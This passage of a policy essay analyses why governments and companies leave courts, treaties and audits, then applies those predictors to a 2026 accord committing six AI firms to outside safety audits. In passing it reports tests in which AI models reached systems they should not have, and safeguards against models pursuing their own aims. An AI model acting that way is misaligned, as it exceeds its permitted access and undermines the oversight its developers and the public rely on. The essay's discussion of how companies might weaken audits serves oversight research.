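Governments and companies also often lost little by leaving. Rwanda could revoke its declaration and keep almost all the benefits of membership (B), whereas Britain would have to leave the whole European Convention.

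The rule assumes that whoever calculates the gain from leaving can act on the result. South Africa's government wanted to leave the ICC but could not do so without parliament. The absence of anyone inside the country or company who can block an exit is therefore a separate predictor, unrelated to how much the party stood to gain.

A government has more reason to leave when it expects many more cases. Tanzania had more than a hundred cases pending, and Venezuela had nationalised enough companies to expect claims for years. Argentina had less reason to leave, because most of its claims came from a single crisis and investors had already filed them by the time leaving might have seemed attractive.

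Having another forum available also affects whether a party leaves, but the effect depends on who chooses that forum. Tesla could choose Texas, which made leaving attractive, and a company that dismisses its auditor chooses the next one. Bolivia gained almost nothing by leaving ICSID, because investors chose the alternative and took most of their claims to other arbitrators.

These predictors come from the same cases they are meant to explain, so it is easy to find a fit. Five yes-or-no predictors can combine in 32 ways, which is more than the number of parties in the table. A fairer test is to apply them to exits that were not used to choose them, such as three from the Inter-American human rights system.

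The inter-American human rights system is based on the American Convention on Human Rights of 1969 and has two main bodies, both part of the Organization of American States. A commission in Washington receives individuals' complaints and makes recommendations. It can pass a case to a court in San José, Costa Rica, whose judgments bind the states that have accepted its jurisdiction by an optional declaration. A state can leave the Convention on one year's notice, and only Trinidad and Tobago and Venezuela have done so. Peru tried to withdraw from the court's jurisdiction while staying in the Convention.

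### Trinidad and Tobago: executions against the clock

Trinidad and Tobago left because the commission was slow. The country's highest court was the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, a panel of judges in London that still hears appeals from several former British colonies. In 1993, in a Jamaican case called *Pratt and Morgan*, the Privy Council held that a prisoner who had waited more than five years for execution would have strong grounds to call the hanging inhuman. The judges thought that domestic appeals should take about two years and complaints to international bodies at most eighteen months, which left eighteen months to spare. If the commission took much longer than that, the five years could run out and the prisoner could avoid execution even if the commission never ruled in his favour.

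Ministers asked the commission to keep to the timetable. It was sympathetic but would not promise to do so. On 26 May 1998 the foreign minister, Ralph Maraj, gave notice of withdrawal in a letter reproduced in the Organization of American States' *American Convention on Human Rights*, the official record of the treaty. He wrote that Trinidad could not let the commission's delays frustrate "the lawful penalty for the crime of murder", and that the country's own courts gave condemned prisoners sufficient protection.

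When Trinidad gave notice, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had apparently not yet ordered it to do anything. Loyola Law School's list of the court's protective orders for the country's prisoners begins the next day, 27 May 1998. More orders followed during the notice year. According to the court, the government dismissed one from May 1999 as "ultra vires and void", meaning outside the court's powers. The government also executed Anthony Briggs, whose life the court had ordered it to preserve.

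Two of the predictors fit this case. Trinidad expected many more complaints from death row, and nobody at home stopped the government. The other three fit poorly. No minister risked prison or losing office, although the government badly wanted to keep hanging murderers. The government also couldn't easily leave only part of the system, because the commission's power to hear individual complaints comes with the Convention. The Privy Council was an alternative forum of a sort, but it was the court that had set the five-year limit.

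Jamaica had the same problem as Trinidad but left only one of the two systems. In August 1997 it told the international bodies to finish each case within a little over seven months, and they refused. That October, according to Cerna's *Denunciation of the American Convention on Human Rights*, it became the first country to leave the UN complaints procedure for civil and political rights. The UN committee had by then decided 67 Jamaican cases and found no violation in only 15. Leaving that procedure took three months and did not affect Jamaica's membership of the underlying covenant. Jamaica stayed in the American Convention, even though the commission could still delay its executions. The Privy Council's deadline therefore cannot by itself explain why Trinidad left the convention.

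Trinidad has never rejoined the Convention, but it gained less than it wanted by leaving. The court went on to judge cases about events before May 1999, including one it decided in 2005. The commission can also review any OAS member under the older American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man, even if the member doesn't belong to the Convention. In 2009 it accepted a complaint on behalf of two more of Trinidad's death-row prisoners.

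### Peru: the partial exit that the court refused

Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, had much more at stake. Baruch Ivcher, an Israeli-born businessman, controlled a television channel that in 1997 reported torture by army intelligence and large payments to Vladimiro Montesinos, Fujimori's intelligence adviser. On the day the channel announced a report on the wiretapping of opposition candidates, the police held a press conference to question Ivcher's citizenship, and the government revoked it a day later. Only Peruvians could own shares in a television company, so a judge suspended Ivcher's rights as majority shareholder and handed the channel to the minority owners.

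The commission sent Ivcher's case to the court in March 1999. A second case concerned constitutional judges whom Congress had dismissed after they ruled against a third term for Fujimori. On 30 May the court ordered a new trial for four Chileans whom a Peruvian military court had convicted of treason. Congress, where Fujimori's party had a majority, voted on 8 July to revoke Peru's declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction. The government gave notice the next day, with "immediate effect", and claimed the withdrawal covered every case it had not yet answered. In August, two Peruvian diplomats went to the court and handed back the papers in Ivcher's case.

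The judges unanimously refused to accept this. In the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Ivcher Bronstein Case* (1999), they reasoned that neither the Convention nor Peru's declaration provided for revoking the declaration. A state could leave the court only by leaving the whole Convention, with a year's notice. Even if revocation had been possible, it could not have taken effect at once. Peru sent the judgment back. Four days after issuing it, the judges complained to the head of the OAS about its return in the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Note of September 28, 1999, from the Court to the Secretary General* (1999).

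The African Court later took the opposite view and held that Rwanda could revoke its declaration, although its protocol had no rule on revocation either. Unlike the judges in San José, it did not treat the declaration as part of the treaty. Whether a government can escape a court's jurisdiction without leaving the treaty can therefore depend on that court's own judges.

Fujimori's government stayed in power for another fourteen months and never took the exit the court had left open. Instead, it refused to take part in the two new cases, as the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights recorded. This is some evidence that the consequences of leaving can deter governments from doing so, though a government that ignores a court has less need to leave it. Fujimori fell in November 2000 after a video showed Montesinos bribing a member of Congress, and on 31 January 2001 the next government withdrew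 the notice.

Colombia, Ecuador and El Salvador, unlike Peru, each reserved the right to withdraw their declarations whenever they thought it advisable. The court might reject such a reservation, since it insists that states cannot add their own limits to its jurisdiction, but the three governments believed they had kept an easy way to leave. The Organization of American States records no attempt by any of them to use it.

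### Venezuela: leaving the whole Convention

Venezuela gave notice in September 2012, a month before a presidential election, that it was leaving the American Convention on Human Rights. According to *Venezuela's Denunciation of the American Convention on Human Rights* (Mejía-Lemos, 2013), Hugo Chávez's government accused the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights of political interference and of taking up cases before Venezuelan courts had dealt with them. It listed several "clearly politicized" cases. One was brought by Leopoldo López, an opposition politician, and the court had ruled in 2011 that he should be free to run for office. Another ended in the court's judgment in *Case of Díaz Peña v. Venezuela* (2012) on 26 June, 72 days before the date on the notice.

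Venezuela had defied the Inter-American Court for years without leaving, though the timing of its exit suggests a reaction to defeat. In 2008 Venezuela's supreme court declared one of the Inter-American Court's judgments unenforceable. Chávez, like Fujimori, had political opponents among the people suing, and he could expect more such cases. A former judge of the Inter-American Court argued that Venezuela's constitution ruled out the withdrawal because it guaranteed citizens access to international human rights bodies, but no Venezuelan institution prevented it. Venezuela praised the UN Human Rights Council, which consists of governments and cannot issue binding judgments, as a better forum.

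Unlike Peru, Venezuela left the whole Convention. This counts against the idea that governments need a partial exit, but perhaps only because a government also gives up little by leaving a human rights treaty completely, since the benefits go mostly to citizens. Zimbabwe, by contrast, would have given up its place in a regional economic community if it had left the Southern African bloc to get away from its tribunal. Whether a government leaves seems to depend on how much the government itself would give up.

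After 10 September 2013 the court could no longer examine new violations in Venezuela, as the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights warned at the time. The country's return is disputed. In July 2019 representatives of Juan Guaidó, the opposition leader whom the OAS treated as Venezuela's legitimate president, deposited a new ratification. The OAS lists Venezuela as a member, but Nicolás Maduro's government, which controlled the police and courts, never accepted this. Vance Center (2024), a legal group that submitted a brief to the court, argued that the ratification was valid and also restored the court's power over the years in between. Unless that argument is right, the exit shielded Maduro's government from the court's scrutiny during its harshest years.

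### Where the pattern fails

Peru and Venezuela fit the idea that leaders leave a court when it threatens their hold on power, but Trinidad does not. A broader predictor, a threat to any policy the government refuses to give up, would cover Trinidad's hangings and Zimbabwe's land seizures. But it would be less reliable, because it would also cover Britain's ban on prisoners voting, and Britain stayed.

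Some parties stayed despite conditions that predict leaving. Kenya remained in the ICC while its president and deputy president faced charges there. The military rulers of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger could have revoked their African Court declarations with a letter, but had not done so by the end of 2025. In the Americas, the highest courts of several countries rejected the Inter-American Court's claim that it could review national laws. According to Mejía-Lemos, none of those countries' governments had tried to leave by early 2013, and they instead argued their case in an OAS working group on reform.

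Hungary and X had little to lose by staying. Hungary had already hosted Netanyahu without serious consequences, and the code X left carried no fines. Both decisions look more like statements of principle, or messages to supporters, than attempts to avoid a loss.

The predictors work better when wanting to leave is separated from managing to leave. A threat to leaders or to a prized policy helps explain why a government starts to leave. Whether it completes the exit, and whether the exit lasts, depends more on who else has a say. Peru, the Gambia, Hungary, Ecuador and Honduras reversed course after a change of government, and South Africa did so because of a court. No government in the table returned because the leader who had withdrawn it changed his mind.

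Weyrauch, in *Exit from intergovernmental organizations*, makes a similar argument about organisations in general. Many governments disagree with the other members and stay anyway, and he thinks they differ from those that leave in how much opposition they expect at home. Coalitions are hard to fit into this theory because a partner can veto an exit, as the Liberal Democrats could have done in Britain, but a small radical party can also push a coalition towards one.

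### A century of departures

Two political scientists, Inken von Borzyskowski of Oxford and Felicity Vabulas of Pepperdine University, have collected a much larger set of cases. They searched news archives for every case since 1914 in which a state left an international organisation or was suspended from one. Their *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026) reports 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across 534 organisations. The annual number has not risen over time, although there are now many more organisations to leave.

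Those figures end before the latest American departures. In January 2026 Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies. Only a handful are formal organisations it belongs to, and some of the others can't be left because they have no member states. One of these is the United Nations University, which published the two researchers' brief.

By some calculations, governments carry out about 10% of their threats to leave. The figure covers only reported threats, so including private ones that came to nothing would make it lower. A threat that a government drops may still have worked. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rates that postal services pay one another for foreign mail. It cancelled the withdrawal after winning better terms.

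About half of the states that leave an organisation later return. The United States left UNESCO under Ronald Reagan, came back in 2003, left again in 2018 and returned in 2023. It is due to leave for a third time on 31 December 2026. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, states return when the organisation changes, when politics at home changes, or when they find they have overestimated their leverage. Only the second explanation fits the courts in the table well.

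Countries that leave face consequences. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), summarizing their book *Exit from International Organizations*, report that firms that rate political risk are more likely to downgrade a country after an exit. Other countries are less likely to sign treaties with it, and it is less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. Some of these exits were suspensions, often after a coup, and a coup would alarm investors anyway. The treaty finding is in line with Schmidt's, though he found that the damage was modest and mainly confined to fellow members.

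### Bargaining, disagreement and decline

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see withdrawal mainly as a bargaining tactic. A dissatisfied government first tries votes, funding and diplomacy. If these fail, it threatens to leave, and sometimes leaves, hoping the other members will change the organisation to get it back.

A state is more likely to leave as its goals diverge from those of the other members, because an outlier is both less satisfied and less able to win a vote. Declining power also makes leaving more likely. A country that expects to have less influence in ten years will get its best deal now, while a rising country can wait for a better one.

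Trinidad fits the first part of this account closely. Most members of the American Convention had given up executing people for murder, so it was an outlier, and it tried to negotiate before it gave notice. But it got nothing from the commission and did not seek to return. Declining power is harder to apply to the cases in the table. The theory assumes that the remaining members would miss the state that leaves, and few of them would have missed Burundi. The judges in San José also could not have offered Fujimori a milder verdict on Ivcher in return for Peru's continued membership, at least not openly.

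One exit does not usually set off others unless the state leaving is powerful. After Britain left the UN's industrial development organisation in 2012, eight countries followed over the next five years. Governments may also leave around the same time because they share a grievance, as several whaling nations did when the International Whaling Commission restricted their catch. The five African Court exits could have either cause, though the gaps between them were mostly long and each government had its own quarrel with the court.

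### The dispute over nationalism

Studies disagree about whether nationalism drives withdrawals, as many commentators claim. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no link in data for 1975–2014, and their 2024 paper, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, repeats this result. Choi (2022), however, concluded that nationalism is an important driver.

Two careful studies could still reach different results. Withdrawals are rare, so a few cases can change the result. Researchers also have to decide what makes a government nationalist, and a party's programme, for example, may be a poor guide to what its leader will do. The period matters too, since data that stop in 2014 leave out Brexit and both of Trump's terms.

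Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that many nationalist governments never leave anything. This is weak evidence against nationalism as an explanation, because it shows only that nationalism is not enough by itself to make a government leave. Suppose that nationalist governments give up two in every thousand of their memberships each year, and other governments give up one. Nationalism would then double the risk, yet nationalist governments would still keep 998 of every thousand memberships each year.

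Hungary under Orbán fits the nationalist explanation well. Rwanda and Trinidad fit it less well, because each objected to something specific that a court or commission was doing. Nearly all the governments in the table talked about sovereignty once they had decided to leave, so their speeches are poor evidence of why they left.

### What American voters think

Leaders may also leave to please voters. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations*, ran four survey experiments in the United States during Trump's first term. In one, they told respondents that international organisations are useful but sometimes fall short, then asked whether the country should remain in them or leave. About 65% preferred to remain, 25% of them "definitely". Another 9% definitely wanted to leave, and 26% probably did.

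Respondents then chose between pairs of imaginary candidates for the 2028 presidential election. The researchers randomly varied each candidate's sex, race, experience and policies, including the policy on withdrawal, to isolate the effect of each. Candidates who wanted to leave imperfect organisations gained support among Republicans and lost it among Democrats. A second version also stated the candidates' party, since respondents might otherwise have guessed it from the withdrawal policy.

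In two other experiments, the researchers varied the reason given for a withdrawal. Support rose when they said the withdrawal served American national interests, mainly among people who identified with neither party. They also tried a dull bureaucratic reason, to check whether any explanation would raise support, and found some evidence that the appeal to national interests mattered in itself. By their count, more than 90% of the justifications for American withdrawals and threats to withdraw since 1919 appealed to national interests, most often cost, security or sovereignty.

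Majority support for staying therefore does little to restrain a president whose own voters want to leave. But the questions used organisations such as NATO and the World Trade Organization as examples, not a court that had just ruled against the United States. A ruling on a subject people care about might change their answers in either direction. The results also do not show how voters elsewhere would react, particularly where opposing the government is dangerous.

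### Strong courts and the missing effect

Despite the fights over courts, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found in several tests that states are no more likely to leave organisations with strong enforcement powers. But their 2024 article on the death of organisations cites one analysis that found more withdrawals where organisations had more authority, and another that found no relationship.

The result is compatible with the cases, because most of them would not be counted in the data. The data include a withdrawal only if a state leaves a formal organisation with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. von Borzyskowski and Vabulas explicitly exclude the American exit from the 1955 treaty with Iran. The American exit from the consular protocol does not count either, since the protocol is a treaty and not an organisation. The five revoked declarations at the African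 Court and the three Inter-American cases do not count because the African Court states remained in the African Union, and Trinidad, Peru and Venezuela were still in the OAS when they gave notice. Zimbabwe does not count because it never left anything. Burundi's departure from the ICC is one of the few cases that resemble the events in the data.

This omission matters because a government that can easily leave part of an organisation has no reason to leave all of it. If organisations with strong courts usually allow partial exit, governments that resent the courts will use it, and full withdrawals will look no more common there than elsewhere.

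The studies also measure how much authority an organisation has, but not whether it has used that authority against the state in question. Suppose that 1% of members leave an ordinary organisation over a decade. Suppose also that in organisations with a strong court, 5% of the members that lose an important case leave, while the rest leave at the ordinary 1% rate. If one member in twenty loses such a case, the overall rate in organisations with a strong court is 1.2%. Losing makes exit five times as likely, but the overall rate is only 0.2 percentage points higher than in ordinary organisations. With three or four withdrawals a year worldwide, a statistical study could easily miss that difference.

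Governments also choose which courts to join. None of the African Union's five largest contributors ever let its citizens sue it at the African Court, so none could withdraw that permission after losing a case. The members of a strong court are disproportionately those that expected to accept its rulings, and a strong organisation may offer benefits its members are reluctant to give up. Either would hide a tendency for states to leave because they lost.

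A direct test would need a record, for every member and every year, of the cases it had lost, those still pending and what it stood to lose in them. Lennox could do something close to this for auditors because so many companies change them, but only twelve states have ever accepted individual complaints at the African Court, and only two have left the American Convention.

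## Outside audits of AI companies

Six American AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors for their safety controls by 31 December 2026. No auditor has reported under this agreement yet, so the predictors of withdrawal drawn from courts, treaties and accounting can be applied to it before any company has been found at fault.

### The accord and its deadlines

President Donald Trump and leaders of the six companies signed the agreement at the White House on 29 September 2026. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and it is also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models,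 did not sign.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four commitments:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including the risk that it hacks into systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
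- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord's text leaves room for later legislation: "it may make sense to codify these steps" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, nobody announced a way to enforce it.

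The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to the steps listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. They set no date for finishing an audit. The White House described all the agreed steps as things the companies "will aim" to do, according to Faisal (2026), *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

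The deadline for the auditor comes a month before the deadline for the standards it would presumably check against. A company could ask its new auditor to help write the standards, but the auditor would then be judging its own work.

### Who picks the auditor and who reads the report

Each company hires its own auditor and presumably pays for it, since the accord provides no other source of money. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could give a specialist laboratory months of access to its unreleased models while another had a consultancy read its policy documents for a week, and both would have kept the promise. Desai's firm sells audits of this kind and would benefit from rules on accreditation, but her point about the missing definitions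 doesn't depend on that.

The auditor's report goes to the board committee. None of the four commitments requires the company to publish it or send it to the government. If the report finds a problem, the company is supposed to fix it under the committee's supervision, but it faces no deadline or penalty and doesn't have to hold back a model in the meantime.

Much therefore depends on the committee's independence, which the accord also leaves to the companies. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace any director. Musk's companies have a poor record on independence, as the Tesla pay case showed. A company may also fail to act on a problem it knows about. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored its own staff's warnings about security for months before a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

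Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord in many ways a step forward for self-regulation, but one that leaves questions unanswered. Helfer's theory of exit clauses partly supports both views, since the six rivals might not have signed anything stricter but may also invest little in an agreement that any of them can drop.

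### Stricter designs

Anthropic's safety policy goes further than the accord by requiring outside review of some Risk Reports. Anthropic appoints the reviewers, subject to the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval, and they must be free of major conflicts of interest. They see the report with few or no redactions and publish their assessment.

In September, Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment, and Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, the nonprofit testing organisation, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

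Whether these evaluators count as independent depends on the definition. Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator should not own shares in the company or depend on it. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, is stricter. Under its conditions, an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company, keep full editorial control, disclose the terms of its access and refuse any payment that depends on its findings. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it would probably fail the forum's test because the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 and plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight. The best evidence will come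 when an evaluator wants to publish something that the company would prefer to keep private.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and many co-authors, sets out a fuller design. It defines an audit as a rigorous check by a third party with deep and secure access to confidential information. The auditor checks whether a company's claims about safety and security are true and whether its systems and practices meet the relevant standards. Tests of a finished model would cover only part of this, because a model can pass every test while its weights are stored on a poorly protected server.

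Brundage and his co-authors also propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers how far to trust an audit. The lowest is a time-limited audit that relies heavily on what the company provides. The highest is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The accord specifies no level. If it did, a company that restricted its auditor's access would have to report a lower level, which outsiders would notice.

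The industry has also been discussing a standards body since Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote an essay on the idea in July 2026. Its effect on whether companies leave audits would depend on who controlled it. It could copy the Gujarat experiment by assigning auditors to companies and paying the auditors from a common fund. But if the companies ran it themselves, they could relax the rules for everyone at once, much as the Southern African governments closed their tribunal together. Faisal reports that, for now, the task force communicates with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects the public.

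### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The act does not require an outside audit, but a company must say to what extent it used outside evaluators. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the act will affect AI policy well beyond the state.

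New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, largely follows California's law and applies from January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, and penalties for repeat violations go up to $3 million. The act doesn't require an outside audit either.

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside audits. Its AI Act sets duties for companies that supply general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. For the models with the greatest risks, signatories generally have to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, saying that it went beyond the law and created legal uncertainty, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety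 and security. The act still applies to Meta, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine suppliers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover. X was in much the same position after it left the disinformation code.

As the earlier cases would suggest, SB 53 has the side effect of discouraging strict promises. It makes a company's promises enforceable while they are in force, which raises the expected loss (L) from making strict ones. It also lets the company change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise removing any promise the company might have trouble keeping.

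### The accusation against OpenAI

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. It had made the same accusation in February over the release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had rated a high risk for cyberattacks. According to the Midas Project, the company's framework then required safeguards against the model pursuing aims of its own, and OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called its framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards applied only to a model that could also act independently over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

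The February dispute is about the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI wrote and can rewrite. A campaign group's accusation is not an adverse finding. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and a court would have to decide whether OpenAI's reading was right.

Duball reports that private plaintiffs have filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face hack, using a different law, California's computer crime statute. A company cannot amend that statute or choose the judge, so the lawsuit may be a more serious threat than the audit.

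### Applying the predictors

Leaders were more determined to leave courts and treaties when they stood to lose something personally. Several AI executives own shares worth billions of dollars, which could lose value if an audit report delayed an important model, though none risks prison because of a bad audit. Musk, who signed for xAI, is the only signatory whose companies appear among the earlier exits, and they appear twice.

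Signatories would lose little by leaving the accord, because membership brings no customers, funding or legal protection. The main benefit of membership is political, since signatories keep the administration's goodwill and can argue that the country does not need a binding law. That benefit would shrink if Congress passed such a law anyway.

Few people could stop an AI company from leaving an outside audit. Anthropic's own policy gives its trust a say over the reviewers. At OpenAI, a safety committee of the nonprofit parent can halt a release, under terms the company agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025. Mark Zuckerberg faces no comparable check at Meta.

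The companies can expect many more findings, which makes them more like Tanzania than Argentina. New models come out every few months, and Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed tests in which a model reached systems it should not have.

There is also another forum, and the company chooses it, as Tesla did and Bolivia could not.

Nearly all the predictors therefore suggest that companies will leave the accord. Yet an open resignation seems unlikely for now, because the accord requires so little that a company can more easily ignore it, as Britain ignored the ruling on prisoners' votes. The greater risk is that companies will leave without attracting attention.

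### Five ways out

| Way out | Cost to the company today | What has raised the cost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the safety framework | Publishing the change and facing criticism | Sunset clauses in investment treaties |
| Change auditor | Briefing a new one | Public filings about disagreements; a regulator that assigns auditors |
| Narrow the auditor's access | Almost nothing if the terms are secret | Unannounced repeat checks |
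| Relocate | Little to reincorporate; a great deal to leave a large market | Laws that apply wherever a company sells |
| Resign from the accord | Some goodwill in Washington | Customers who insist on membership |

The easiest way for a company to escape a promise openly is to amend it. With a sunset clause, a company could weaken its rules for future models, but the old rules would still apply to any model already in training. People who relied on Anthropic's promise to pause would then have had some of the protection that investors get. A sunset clause would also make companies more reluctant to promise anything.

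The accord does not require a company to tell anyone that it changed auditors after seeing a draft it disliked. Rules like those for financial auditors would require disclosure, but Lennox found that companies shopped for favorable opinions even where such rules applied, so assigning auditors to companies is the stronger remedy. An audit contract could also let a dismissed auditor finish and deliver its report, just as the International Criminal Court can finish matters already before it when a state leaves.

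Restricting an auditor's access is harder to detect than dismissing the auditor, because the auditor stays. Suppose an auditor with full access has a 30% chance of finding a problem that would force a delay costing $2 billion, so the expected loss (L) is $600 million. If the company lets the auditor see only released models, the chance falls to 10%, which removes two thirds of the expected loss (a) and saves $400 million. If nobody finds out, the damage to the company's reputation (R) is close to zero and the company gains from the restriction. If the auditor must publish a list of the models it could not examine, R might well exceed $400 million. This makes the AI Evaluator Forum's demand that evaluators disclose the terms of their access more important than it may seem.

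Moving its headquarters or reincorporating elsewhere would not take a company outside the EU's AI Act, which covers models sold in the EU wherever the supplier is based. California's SB 53 would probably still apply to a company that served Californians. Reincorporation would matter more for lawsuits by shareholders, who might sue directors for ignoring a bad audit. Tesla, a Texas company, requires shareholders to hold a 3% stake to bring such suits. If SpaceX, also a Texas company, set the same threshold, its shareholders would need a stake that was worth about $53 billion when SpaceX went public.

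Resigning from the accord would become expensive for an AI company if something valuable depended on membership, as IOI's sales to large brands depended on its palm oil certificates. Government agencies, banks and insurers could create that dependence by dealing only with AI companies that have a current audit.

The companies could also try to end the mechanism for everyone. Duball notes that Congress has already tried to override state AI laws. A federal law that overrode these laws without replacing them would free every developer from SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and no company would have to announce its withdrawal.

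### Where the comparison is weak

Six AI companies are too few for the statistical methods researchers used to expose opinion shopping among thousands of companies. If two of the six change auditor in 2027, researchers won't be able to estimate what the old auditors would have written. But the press would report each change, which it rarely does when a small listed company dismisses its accountants.

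In a small market, an auditor also depends more on each client. An accounting firm with a thousand clients can afford to lose one, but a firm that audits three AI companies would lose perhaps a third of its income from AI audits if one left. However, a company that dismissed a well-known evaluator might struggle to find another that outsiders trusted. Either side could therefore have more bargaining power, depending on how many credible evaluators there are.

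AI also changes much faster than the things that courts and accountants judge. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A six-month audit may describe a model that the company has already replaced, and the company could truthfully say that the finding is out of date. Accountants have had more than a century to agree on what fair accounts look like, but two competent AI evaluators may still honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous, so a company may sometimes be right to replace a harsh auditor.

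An AI auditor needs more cooperation than a court does. Judges in Strasbourg or Arusha can rule against a government that refuses to take part, using evidence from the person who is suing. An evaluator without access to the models, the internal records and staff who can explain them has very little to report. Anthropic also has a legitimate reason to withhold some details that could help attackers or competitors, and an outsider cannot easily tell when security is only an excuse. An AI company could therefore keep the same auditor and remain in the accord while withholding the evidence the auditor would need to find it at fault.
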